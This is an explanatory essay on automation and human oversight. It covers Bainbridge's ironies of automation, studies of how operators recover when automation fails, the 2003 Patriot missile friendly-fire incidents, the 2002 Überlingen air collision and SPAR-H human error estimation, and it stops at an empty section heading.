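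Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where this was impossible, train on simulators. Because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted the training to teach general ways of solving problems. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a situation. The most successful automation, which rarely requires operators to step in, may require the most spending on training. She also suspected that the plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

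*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument about automation to training, procedures and design. Engineers use all four to reduce variation in how people work, but few would succeed if people did not adapt their work to the situation. When assembly-line workers stop adapting and work to rule, production slows.

Bainbridge's paper is five pages of reasoning supported by a handful of studies, and later tests on pilots confirm only part of it. Gawron describes a 2014 experiment by Casner and colleagues, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up, but they did worse at navigating without the flight computer and at recognising failures without automatic help. In 2006, instructors rated 110 professional pilots in simulated flights, and those who used automation were worse at scanning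 instruments and flying by hand. The two studies disagree about the physical skills that Bainbridge discussed first, and the evidence that thinking skills fade comes from the smaller study.

Factory accident records fit her claim about leftover tasks better. In Swedish data from the 1980s, a quarter of accidents involving machine control systems happened while the operator was correcting a disturbance, such as freeing stuck material. A later review of automated production concluded that automation tends to make accidents less frequent but more severe.

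### Recovering when the automation fails

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether relying on a computer to make decisions leaves people less able to take over when it fails. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Depending on the condition, the program gave no help, suggested a decision, acted with the person's agreement, acted unless the person vetoed it, or did everything itself. The program then failed, and the participants had to decide on their own.

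People with lower situation awareness were slower to decide after the automation failed. Gawron reports that the share of correct responses was highest among people who had worked manually throughout and lowest among those who had used full automation. Endsley and Kiris mainly blamed the change from active to passive processing. Working out a route requires considering why the other routes are worse, and someone who has only watched the answer appear lacks that knowledge when the program stops.

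This result suggested that a middle level of automation, which keeps people involved, might be best, but the next experiments gave less clear results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, reports a test of thirty people on a different control task. This time situation awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation, but the degree of automation had almost no relation to how well people recovered.

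Linda Onnasch and colleagues tried to settle the matter in a meta-analysis published in 2014. They found 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. In each, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and measured how far the two rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

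Three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare. If performance rises with automation in two pairs and falls in the third, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A τ of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Onnasch and colleagues treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
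|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The result for workload was borderline statistically significant, and the result for situation awareness only just reached significance.

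The effect looked strongest in six experiments that compared software that helps people understand a situation with software that selects the action for them. In these, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. The recovery figure is weak evidence, because at least half of the six experiments did not measure recovery. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps a person in touch with the situation, and that people should do at least some of the choosing and acting wherever recovery matters. They rejected the simple rule that medium automation is best, because they found no level that brought the gains without drawbacks.

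Tau shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so the meta-analysis treats an operator who recovers a second late the same as one who recovers a minute late. None of the experiments let participants experience failures beforehand, though other research has found that such experience affects how people use automation. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute the last point. They looked at the four experiments that had not used students and found little sign of the trade-off. They then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic scenarios in a full replica of a control room, with four degrees of automation in their procedures. More automation did not change their performance, and it improved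 their situation awareness.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that Jamieson and Skraaning's study did not properly test the theory. When Jamieson and Skraaning first compared their results with the older ones, they had no measure of manual performance after the automation failed completely, which is the side of the trade-off that should concern operators. But the meta-analysis had little evidence on this either, since only one of its studies of experts measured recovery, and that one found no effect. The lumberjack effect is reasonably well supported for people with a few hours of practice at a simple task, but it remains an open question for experienced crews.

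Studies of cars that steer and brake for themselves under the driver's supervision are no more consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others found workload much the same as in manual driving. In a simulator experiment described by Gawron, eighteen airline pilots reported that their thoughts had strayed from the task 21 per cent of the time when the flight went to plan, but only 7 per cent when something unusual happened. How much people have to do may matter as much as the level of automation, which may explain some of the variation among the driving studies.

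### Showing what the machine is doing

One way to try to help passive operators keep track of a machine is to display more of what it is doing, which designers call transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments on it in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Transparent displays brought the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual components of a plant, but not in the third experiment, where it took over the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that transparency will work for automation that behaves like an agent.

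One possible reason is that a display can show everything important about a pump controller at a glance, namely the target, the current flow and the valve position. But automation that carries out a procedure makes a series of choices, each depending on what it found at the previous step, so an operator has to reconstruct the reasoning to check it. Bainbridge had seen this difficulty and argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, and work at a pace, that the person can follow, even if a different method would be more efficient.

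An explanation written by the machine would shorten the reconstruction, but the operator would then be like an approver who has only the requester's description. Checking the explanation would also take time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer advice because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

Bainbridge also speculated that a display could be too easy to understand. People remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so an operator who takes everything in without effort may learn less about how the plant works. This would matter only in an emergency that the display did not cover.

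A display that does not show a failure can badly mislead operators, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. In March 2003 a British aircraft flew towards its base in Kuwait with a fault in the equipment that identified it as friendly, and the crew probably had no indication of the fault in the cockpit.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its software classifies them. According to MIT Technology Review, operators see these classifications as icons on a screen. The system also sends coded signals that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6).

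*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of Patriot's automatic mode by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system built to meet the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step of the engagement. The Army took the results as proof that the mode worked, then reduced training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, but he did not persuade the people responsible for the system.

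The first shootdown happened before dawn on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot battery fired on a British Tornado descending towards its base. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's equipment sent an identification request and received no reply. The battery crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

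The British board of inquiry found several things that could have prevented this:

- *Classification.* The Patriot software recognised anti-radiation missiles by broad criteria that covered types from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- *Identification.* The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some such faults gave the aircrew no warning, so they could not use the procedure for flying without it. An unencrypted code would have been a second chance, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
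- *Communications.* The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- *Training.* The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general types of threat, not the specific Iraqi ones, and not false alarms.

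The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting might have killed them if it had been a real missile.

After this incident, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. Later, electromagnetic interference with the radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries, who wanted only to be prepared, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, turned on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the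 heat of the moment.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared these errors with the volume of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The two wrong shots amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, but they were also 2 of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent. When real targets are this rare, a large share of the targets that even a very accurate classifier identifies will be false, and a crew that trusts every classification will act on them.

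The Defense Science Board criticised the identification system's poor performance, which had already been seen in exercises, and the weak links between Patriot and other air defences. It also found that Patriot's operating methods were suited to a heavy missile attack, not to the war being fought. It recommended giving operators more control. The Tornado case suggests that this would not be enough by itself, because the crew launched that missile themselves. They had a minute to decide, and their only evidence was the computer's classification and the lack of a reply.

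The crews' training receives the harshest criticism. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army report on how well the system suited its users, says that tests had repeatedly shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and news of it did not reach the crews' training. Training consisted of rote drills, and crews who passed them were considered ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

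This evidence supports Bainbridge less strongly than it seems to, because part of the problem was that the crews had never had the skills, rather than that they had lost them. General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. Richard and colleagues make the same point about operators who supervise software agents.

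The Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, the officer had to answer for a shot over which he had little authority because of the automation.

The U.S. Army announced changes to hardware, software and tactics in December 2004. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

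### Warnings and built-in limits

Most of the technology in the Patriot's control station gave the crew information. The launchers' standby setting, however, prevented a shot whatever the crew believed. Railways and power grids use both kinds of safeguard. A signal at danger is only an instruction to stop, whereas a padlock on a high-voltage switch physically prevents an engineer from closing it.

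A built-in limit belongs at level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it applies whatever the person decides. But it settles only one narrow matter, as a padlock does on a grid, so it can coexist with a lot of human discretion. Limits on the tools of software agents rely on this coexistence.

The clearest reason to prefer a limit to a warning is that an operator may not have time to act on the warning. Bainbridge says that manual shutdown may be acceptable if the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can sometimes gain time with manual responses they have practised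 until they need little thought.

A limit also needs a safe state to fall back on. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Pilots cannot shut down an aircraft in flight, so a device that stopped whatever looked dangerous might make matters worse.

The third consideration is whether the device can detect the condition it is meant to prevent. A padlock does not need to detect anything. A Patriot launcher that could not fire at any aircraft giving the friendly reply would have spared many aircraft, but not the Tornado, which gave no reply. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A limit on firing into such a corridor would depend on where an aircraft was, so it would have worked even with the Tornado's identification equipment broken. However, an enemy who discovered the corridor could use it.

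Bainbridge also advises designers to check the effect of an operator's actions rather than their order, except where the order itself matters. For example, a limit on the pressure in a tank lets the operator find an unusual way of keeping it down, whereas a device that forces the operator to open valve A before valve B relies on the designer having foreseen every situation.

A limit can also block the right action in a case its designer did not expect. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew permission for Patriot batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was a procedure rather than a device, but it acted as a limit on anyone who obeyed it. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. He considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

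People also bypass limits that interrupt their work. Gawron cites a Japanese analysis of factory accidents in which workers had turned off the power to safety devices or entered caged areas despite warnings. Workers have a motive to do this when a device stops production several times a day for harmless reasons, and managers who want the output may not look closely. This is another form of practical drift, in which workers bypass a device instead of a rule. A limit that workers have disabled without telling others may be more dangerous than no limit, because other people still rely on it.

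Designers must also decide how work resumes after a stop. Gawron notes that they rarely give much thought to the restart, though an automated machine stopped partway through a job may move unexpectedly when somebody switches it back on. The F/A-18 was lost in much the same way. The launchers were safe on standby, but returning them to ready also allowed the automatic mode to fire. Requiring a separate order to fire would have let the officer prepare the launchers without launching anything.

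## The Überlingen air collision and how the factors fail together

The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns found faults in software, identification equipment, communications and training. A list of faults does not show how they combined or whether fixing one of them would have saved the aircraft. Working that out requires a model that covers people, rules and machines together.

After decades of research on industrial risk, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the control of a hazardous process as a set of layers in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Governments pass laws, regulators and industry associations turn them into rules, companies turn the rules into policies and plans, and operators carry out the plans. Reports of what actually happens should travel back up. Rasmussen complained that lawyers, economists, psychologists and engineers each studied their own layer,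 and that too few people studied how the layers affect each other.

He also described how work changes over time. Operators usually have some freedom in how they do a job, within the limits of what the company can afford, how much work staff can sustain, and what is safe. Managers push to cut costs and staff push to reduce their workload, so daily practice tends to move towards the point where accidents happen. People may not notice, because a hazardous system has several defences, and weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold.

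Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each made decisions that suited their own department, and none could easily see the combined effect. When decisions combine in this way, an ordinary variation in one person's behaviour can set off an accident. Rasmussen argued that if that particular slip had been prevented, something else would very likely have caused the accident at another time. His account resembles Snook's practical drift, but gives more weight to the commercial pressure behind it.

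### Leveson's control-structure model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of the analysts of the Black Hawk shootdown, built a method on Rasmussen's layers. She treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when the people and devices in charge of a process do not keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

In Leveson's account, every controller, whether a person or a machine, takes actions, gets feedback, and holds a model of the process's present state and how it will respond. A thermostat's model is little more than the last temperature reading, while a pilot's covers where the other aircraft are and what they are about to do. Managers control their staff in the same way, acting through rosters and rules and getting feedback from audits.

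Control can fail in four ways:

1. Nobody takes an action that safety requires.
2. Somebody takes an unsafe action.
3. The right action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

After finding such an action, the analyst asks what feedback and what understanding of the process made it seem right. The method is especially useful when two parties control the same process, because their combined actions may cause harm even when each acts sensibly on its own understanding.

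### The night of 1 July 2002

A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided at night above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both people on the Boeing died, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a page of lessons from the American aviation regulator. Germany had delegated control of that airspace to Swiss air traffic control in Zurich. The German accident investigators reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar data and four interviews with the controller, and published their findings in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

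Both aircraft carried TCAS, an on-board system that works independently of the ground. It queries the equipment on nearby aircraft, predicts how close they will come, and first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger persists, it calls out an order to climb or descend, about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The two systems coordinate their first orders so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

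Two controllers were on duty at the Zurich control centre. Ten technicians were about to change how the centre divided its airspace, which meant putting the radar into a reduced "fallback" mode and disconnecting the main telephone lines. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | On the ground | In the air |
|---|---|---|
| 21:13–21:23 | The radar goes into fallback mode, one controller leaves to rest, and technicians switch off the direct telephone lines | |
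| 21:26:36 | The remaining controller clears the Boeing to 36,000 feet | The Boeing arrives there at 21:29:50 |
| 21:30:11 | The controller does not notice the conflict | The Tupolev's crew report at 36,000 feet, 64 nautical miles from the Boeing |
| 21:33:24 | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, who start trying to phone Zurich | The Tupolev's crew have just seen the Boeing on their display |
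| 21:34:42 | | Both on-board systems announce traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet | Its crew begin to descend |
| 21:34:56 | | The on-board systems order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | The Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:19 | The controller misses a call from the Boeing | The Boeing's crew report their descent |
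| 21:35:32 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

### What each party knew

The controller gave his first order a minute too late. To keep the required spacing with a normal rate of descent, he needed to give it by 21:33:49. He was busy at the next workstation with a delayed Airbus landing at Friedrichshafen. The two workstations used different radio frequencies and radar scales, and he moved between them by rolling his chair. He tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system had a fault.

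The controller did not know how poor his feedback was. A visual warning would normally have appeared on both screens about two and a half minutes before the collision, but the fallback mode removed it, and nothing on the screen indicated that it was gone. His paper strips for the flights did not list a point where the two routes crossed. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the danger and called eleven times without reaching him. They did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate with him first. The BFU agreed with that choice, since a broadcast would probably have confused everyone and the pilots might not have been listening.

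The controller also turned away from the two aircraft too soon. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus, whose crew had called again. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not show clearly until 21:35:24. The Boeing's crew reported the descent five seconds earlier, as soon as their frequency was free, but the Airbus's call on the other frequency overlapped with theirs. TCAS could not send its orders to the ground automatically because it had no active link.

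In the Tupolev, an instructor was in command and another captain was flying. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out the system's instruction to climb. The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller's second order then interrupted their discussion and seemed to settle it. The controller also said that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

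The BFU suggests that the instructor may have trusted controllers more than the system, or may not have known that it normally gives the other aircraft the opposite order. The BFU could not establish which. He was choosing between an urgent instruction from a controller who seemed able to see all the traffic and a system that Russian rules did not require on domestic flights. But the system's order took account of the Boeing's order to descend, which the controller did not know about.

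The rules gave the instructor little help. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, told pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve conflicts. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS orders. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions and the TCAS order to climb as a recommendation, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous rules in different ways.

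The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the warning sounded, because the copilot was in the lavatory. Within two seconds he obeyed the order to descend. The BFU found that the crew had reacted correctly, but their descent helped to cause the collision.

### How the night shift came to depend on one person

Zurich's night staffing is an example of Rasmussen's drift. The roster had once provided three controllers, so two could work while the third took a break. During quiet periods the break grew longer. When a staff shortage cut the roster to two, the controllers kept taking long breaks, which left one working alone. Management had known about this for years and tolerated it.

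The company had written rules for a controller working alone by day. They required that a supervisor watch the traffic and that help be available in time. At night the lone controller was also the supervisor, and his colleague was resting in a lounge out of earshot.

A warning came in May 2001, when the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft come too close. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but the scale was one of the features that the fallback mode removed in July 2002.

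In Leveson's terms, the managers failed to act on either the staffing or the technical work. The company's safety department had a risk manager, but nobody told the department about the work. The notice about the work did not mention that the fallback mode would disable the visual warning. Two additional staff members in the control room could have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there, and he took one of them for another technician.

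### Removing one factor at a time

A simple way to see how the factors combined is to change one, keep the others the same, and ask whether the aircraft would still have collided. Some of the answers below come from the BFU or from simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Others are guesses based on the timeline.

| Change | Collision? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aircraft has TCAS | Almost certainly avoided | The Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing |
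| The controller gives no order | Probably avoided | In a simulation, the first TCAS orders separate the aircraft safely if both crews obey; BFU assumes the Tupolev's crew would have |
| TCAS has newer software | Probably avoided | In a simulation, it reverses its orders in time, provided the Boeing's crew obey |
| The visual warning works | Probably avoided | It would have come almost two minutes before the controller's order |
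| The second controller stays | Probably avoided | Guess about what the controller would have noticed |
| The telephones work | Probably avoided | Guess about whether he would have answered Karlsruhe |
| The rules clearly put TCAS first | Possibly avoided | Guess about the instructor's choice |
| The controller hears the Boeing's report | Probably not avoided | Only 13 seconds remained |
| Both controllers read the notice about the work | Probably not avoided | It did not explain the loss of the warning |

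The two aircraft would probably have been safe if only one of the two safeguards, TCAS or the controller's late order, had acted. Instead, the crews received the two instructions seven seconds apart, and each crew followed a different one.

TCAS could not correct this because of a condition in its software. It could reverse its instructions when a crew did the opposite, but only if the aircraft had already crossed in height and were at least 100 feet apart. Both were descending at nearly the same rate, with less than 100 feet between them, so TCAS kept telling the Tupolev's crew to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend faster. The designers had included the condition to avoid frequent reversals, which would make pilots distrust the system. Engineers had already developed the modification that Eurocontrol simulated, but the aircraft did not have it.

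The staffing and the maintenance interacted in a similar way. The BFU thought the radar in fallback mode was good enough for safe operation, and that one controller could in general have handled three aircraft safely. Each arrangement may have been tolerable separately, but the fallback mode removed the equipment that would have caught a lone controller's mistake, which made a second controller especially valuable that night. Nobody assessed the two arrangements together, because the technicians planned the maintenance and the controllers arranged their own breaks.

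Several of these changes would probably have prevented the collision on their own, so any of those factors could be blamed for all of it. This makes it hard to give each factor a percentage of the cause, which is a problem for any numerical weighting. The collision also fits Perrow's description of a normal accident, because two safety systems interacted in a way that nobody in either cockpit or the control room could see, with 36 seconds left to work it out.

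The answers are not equally reliable. Software follows fixed rules, so engineers can replay the recorded flights and calculate what a different version would have done. The figure of 1,100 feet comes from subtraction. What people would have done is much less certain. A second controller might have spotted the conflict, or might have helped with the telephone problem instead. The BFU remarks that a controller at night risks losing track of the traffic because there is too little to do, so removing the Airbus would not have guaranteed the attention of the controller on duty either.

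Changing one factor also changes others. With working telephones, the controller would have finished with Friedrichshafen earlier and would have been at a different workstation when the aircraft converged. The recordings cannot show what would have happened after that. A clear rule might not have been enough by itself, since the Tupolev's manual already prohibited the manoeuvre its crew carried out. The crew had taken a TCAS course and passed a test, but had never practised responding to a TCAS order in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had practised this, but had never trained for a TCAS order that contradicted the controller.

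### The near miss in Japan and the new rule

A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided south-west of Tokyo. A trainee controller ordered the wrong aircraft, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS instructed its crew to climb and the crew of the other jet, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. It was daytime, and the 747's crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The violent manoeuvre injured about a hundred people.

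The control rooms, crews and original mistakes differed in the two cases, but both involved a late or mistaken order from the ground and no firm rule about which instruction took priority. This supports Rasmussen's argument that removing one trigger does not prevent an accident, because another can still set it off. At Überlingen the crews could see each other's lights, but at night and at a closing speed of about 700 knots they could not judge height or distance until the last few seconds, so they could not rely on sight as a last resort.

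Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS order even when a controller gives a contrary one. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the order immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. For about half a minute, the rule moves the right to decide from the controller to the pilots. A later version of the TCAS software, introduced from 2008, is also better at reversing an order when one crew does not comply.

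Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted criticism that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal. The new rule for pilots did not address those problems, because it settled a conflict that should arise only after air traffic control has failed.

### Hindsight and the choice of causes

Critics argue that the results of this kind of analysis depend on who carries it out. An analyst using Leveson's model has to decide which people and organisations belong in the control structure and how far up Rasmussen's layers to go. "Nobody took a necessary action" is an especially loose category, because after an accident an analyst can nearly always name something that somebody could have done.

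Several countries that took part in the Überlingen investigation attached their own statements to the final report. They all had the same recordings, but each drew attention to somebody else's part in the accident. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted less emphasis on individuals and more on the Swiss company's management. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision because they could hear the controller's orders to the Tupolev. Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev had descended below the 35,000 feet it was cleared to. If it had levelled off there, the gap would have been about 110 feet, which might just have been enough.

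Investigators know in hindsight which of the night's signals mattered, but the controller had to choose among all of them. Rasmussen warned that people never follow written procedures to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule.

Defenders of the method reply that analysts using it must ask why each action made sense to the person who took it, and so must set aside what became known later. Johnson's (2004) *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, a second analysis of the accident, began this way, with a more detailed timeline from the viewpoint of both crews and the controller. This helps reduce hindsight bias, but two analysts can still draw the control structure differently.

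People had recorded several of the weaknesses before the collision, so hindsight did not invent them. Conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller had nearly caused two jets to collide in Japan. After two near misses at Zurich, Swiss investigators and regulators had expressed concern about controllers working alone, and the company had answered that the practice was common elsewhere. Hindsight may still make these warnings look more significant than they were at the time, because no one has counted how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

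## Putting numbers on the factors

Accident investigators can ask what would have prevented a collision after it happens, but engineers who assess nuclear power plants must work out what could go wrong beforehand. They list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each step. They can consult maintenance records for a pump, but for people they use human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely a crew is to fail at a given task under given conditions.

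The result is a human error probability. If it is 0.01, the crew would fail about once in a hundred attempts. Analysts also want to know how much organisation, procedure and technology each raise this probability, so that the plant's owner can compare them on one numerical scale and decide whether to rewrite a procedure, move a display or change how shifts work together.

Analysts used to look up a task's error rate in a handbook. The standard one, from 1983, sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) and has tables of error rates for tasks such as choosing the right valve. Analysts had to match any other task to one in the tables, which took a lot of training. In 1995 the Idaho National Laboratory produced a simpler method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This method, now called SPAR-H, was last revised in 2005. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance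 Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains that its users no longer match whole tasks and look only for the conditions that affect a task.

### How SPAR-H works

SPAR-H starts from a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, meaning any thinking or deciding, or 0.001 for action, such as turning a switch. The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for an ordinary condition, higher for a bad one and lower for a good one.

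P = B × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₈

P is the error probability, B is the base rate, and the Ms are the multipliers. Time has the widest range. Barely enough time multiplies the base rate by 10, far more than enough multiplies it by 0.01, and too little makes failure certain. The 2005 version has these multipliers for procedures, interface and work processes:

| Condition | Rating | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
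| Procedures | Not available | 50 | 50 |
| | Incomplete | 20 | 20 |
| | Available but poor | 5 | 5 |
| | Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| | Designed to aid diagnosis | 0.5 | – |
| Interface | Missing or misleading | 50 | 50 |
| | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| | Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| | Good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | 5 |
| | Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| | Good | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The interface includes displays, controls and labels. Work processes cover most of what a plant's managers would call organisation, including planning, supervision, communication and safety culture. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) call work processes a "catch-all". Staffing, which was important at Überlingen, has no condition of its own.

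If enough conditions are bad, the product goes above 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which M is the product of all the multipliers:

P = (B × M) / (B × (M − 1) + 1)

This multiplies the odds instead of the probability. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. If M is 100, the odds become 100 to 99, which is a probability just over one half.

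### A worked example

Suppose a tube bursts inside one of a reactor's steam generators, and the crew have to work out which one. Their procedure is ambiguous (5), the gauge they need cannot be seen from their desk (10), and the previous shift did not mention maintenance in progress (2). All other conditions are ordinary. Multiplying these factors by the base rate of 0.01 gives 5 × 10 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.0. Because three conditions are bad, the correction applies and lowers the probability to about 0.50.

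The plant can now mend one condition at a time:

| Condition mended | Product of multipliers | Probability under SPAR-H's rule | Probability if the correction always applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Work processes | 50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Procedures | 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Interface | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Moving the gauge is the best repair, followed by rewriting the procedure. Better communication between shifts seems to achieve nothing only because of the correction rule. It improves work processes, which leaves two bad conditions, too few for the correction to apply. Whaley and colleagues use the correction only if the probability would otherwise exceed 1. Under that rule, the starting probability stays at 1.0, and improving work processes halves it.

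The order of the repairs is the same under all these rules because removing the largest multiplier always helps most. That order therefore depends on the rating the analyst chose and the number the developers attached to it, and either could easily have been different. Whaley and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell an incomplete procedure from a poor one. If the analyst in the example had chosen "incomplete", the multiplier would have been 20, and rewriting the procedure would have been a better repair than moving the gauge.

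The developers' numbers have also changed. In the 1995 version, the multiplier was 5 for poor procedures, 5 for a poor interface in an old plant, and 10 for poor crew dynamics, the forerunner of work processes. Improving crew dynamics would then have been the best repair, leaving a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for either of the others. The developers later broadened the definition of this factor, so the two versions are not strictly comparable. Still, an owner who followed the method in both years could have ranked the same repair first with the old numbers and last with the new ones, even if the control room had not changed.

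### Where the multipliers come from

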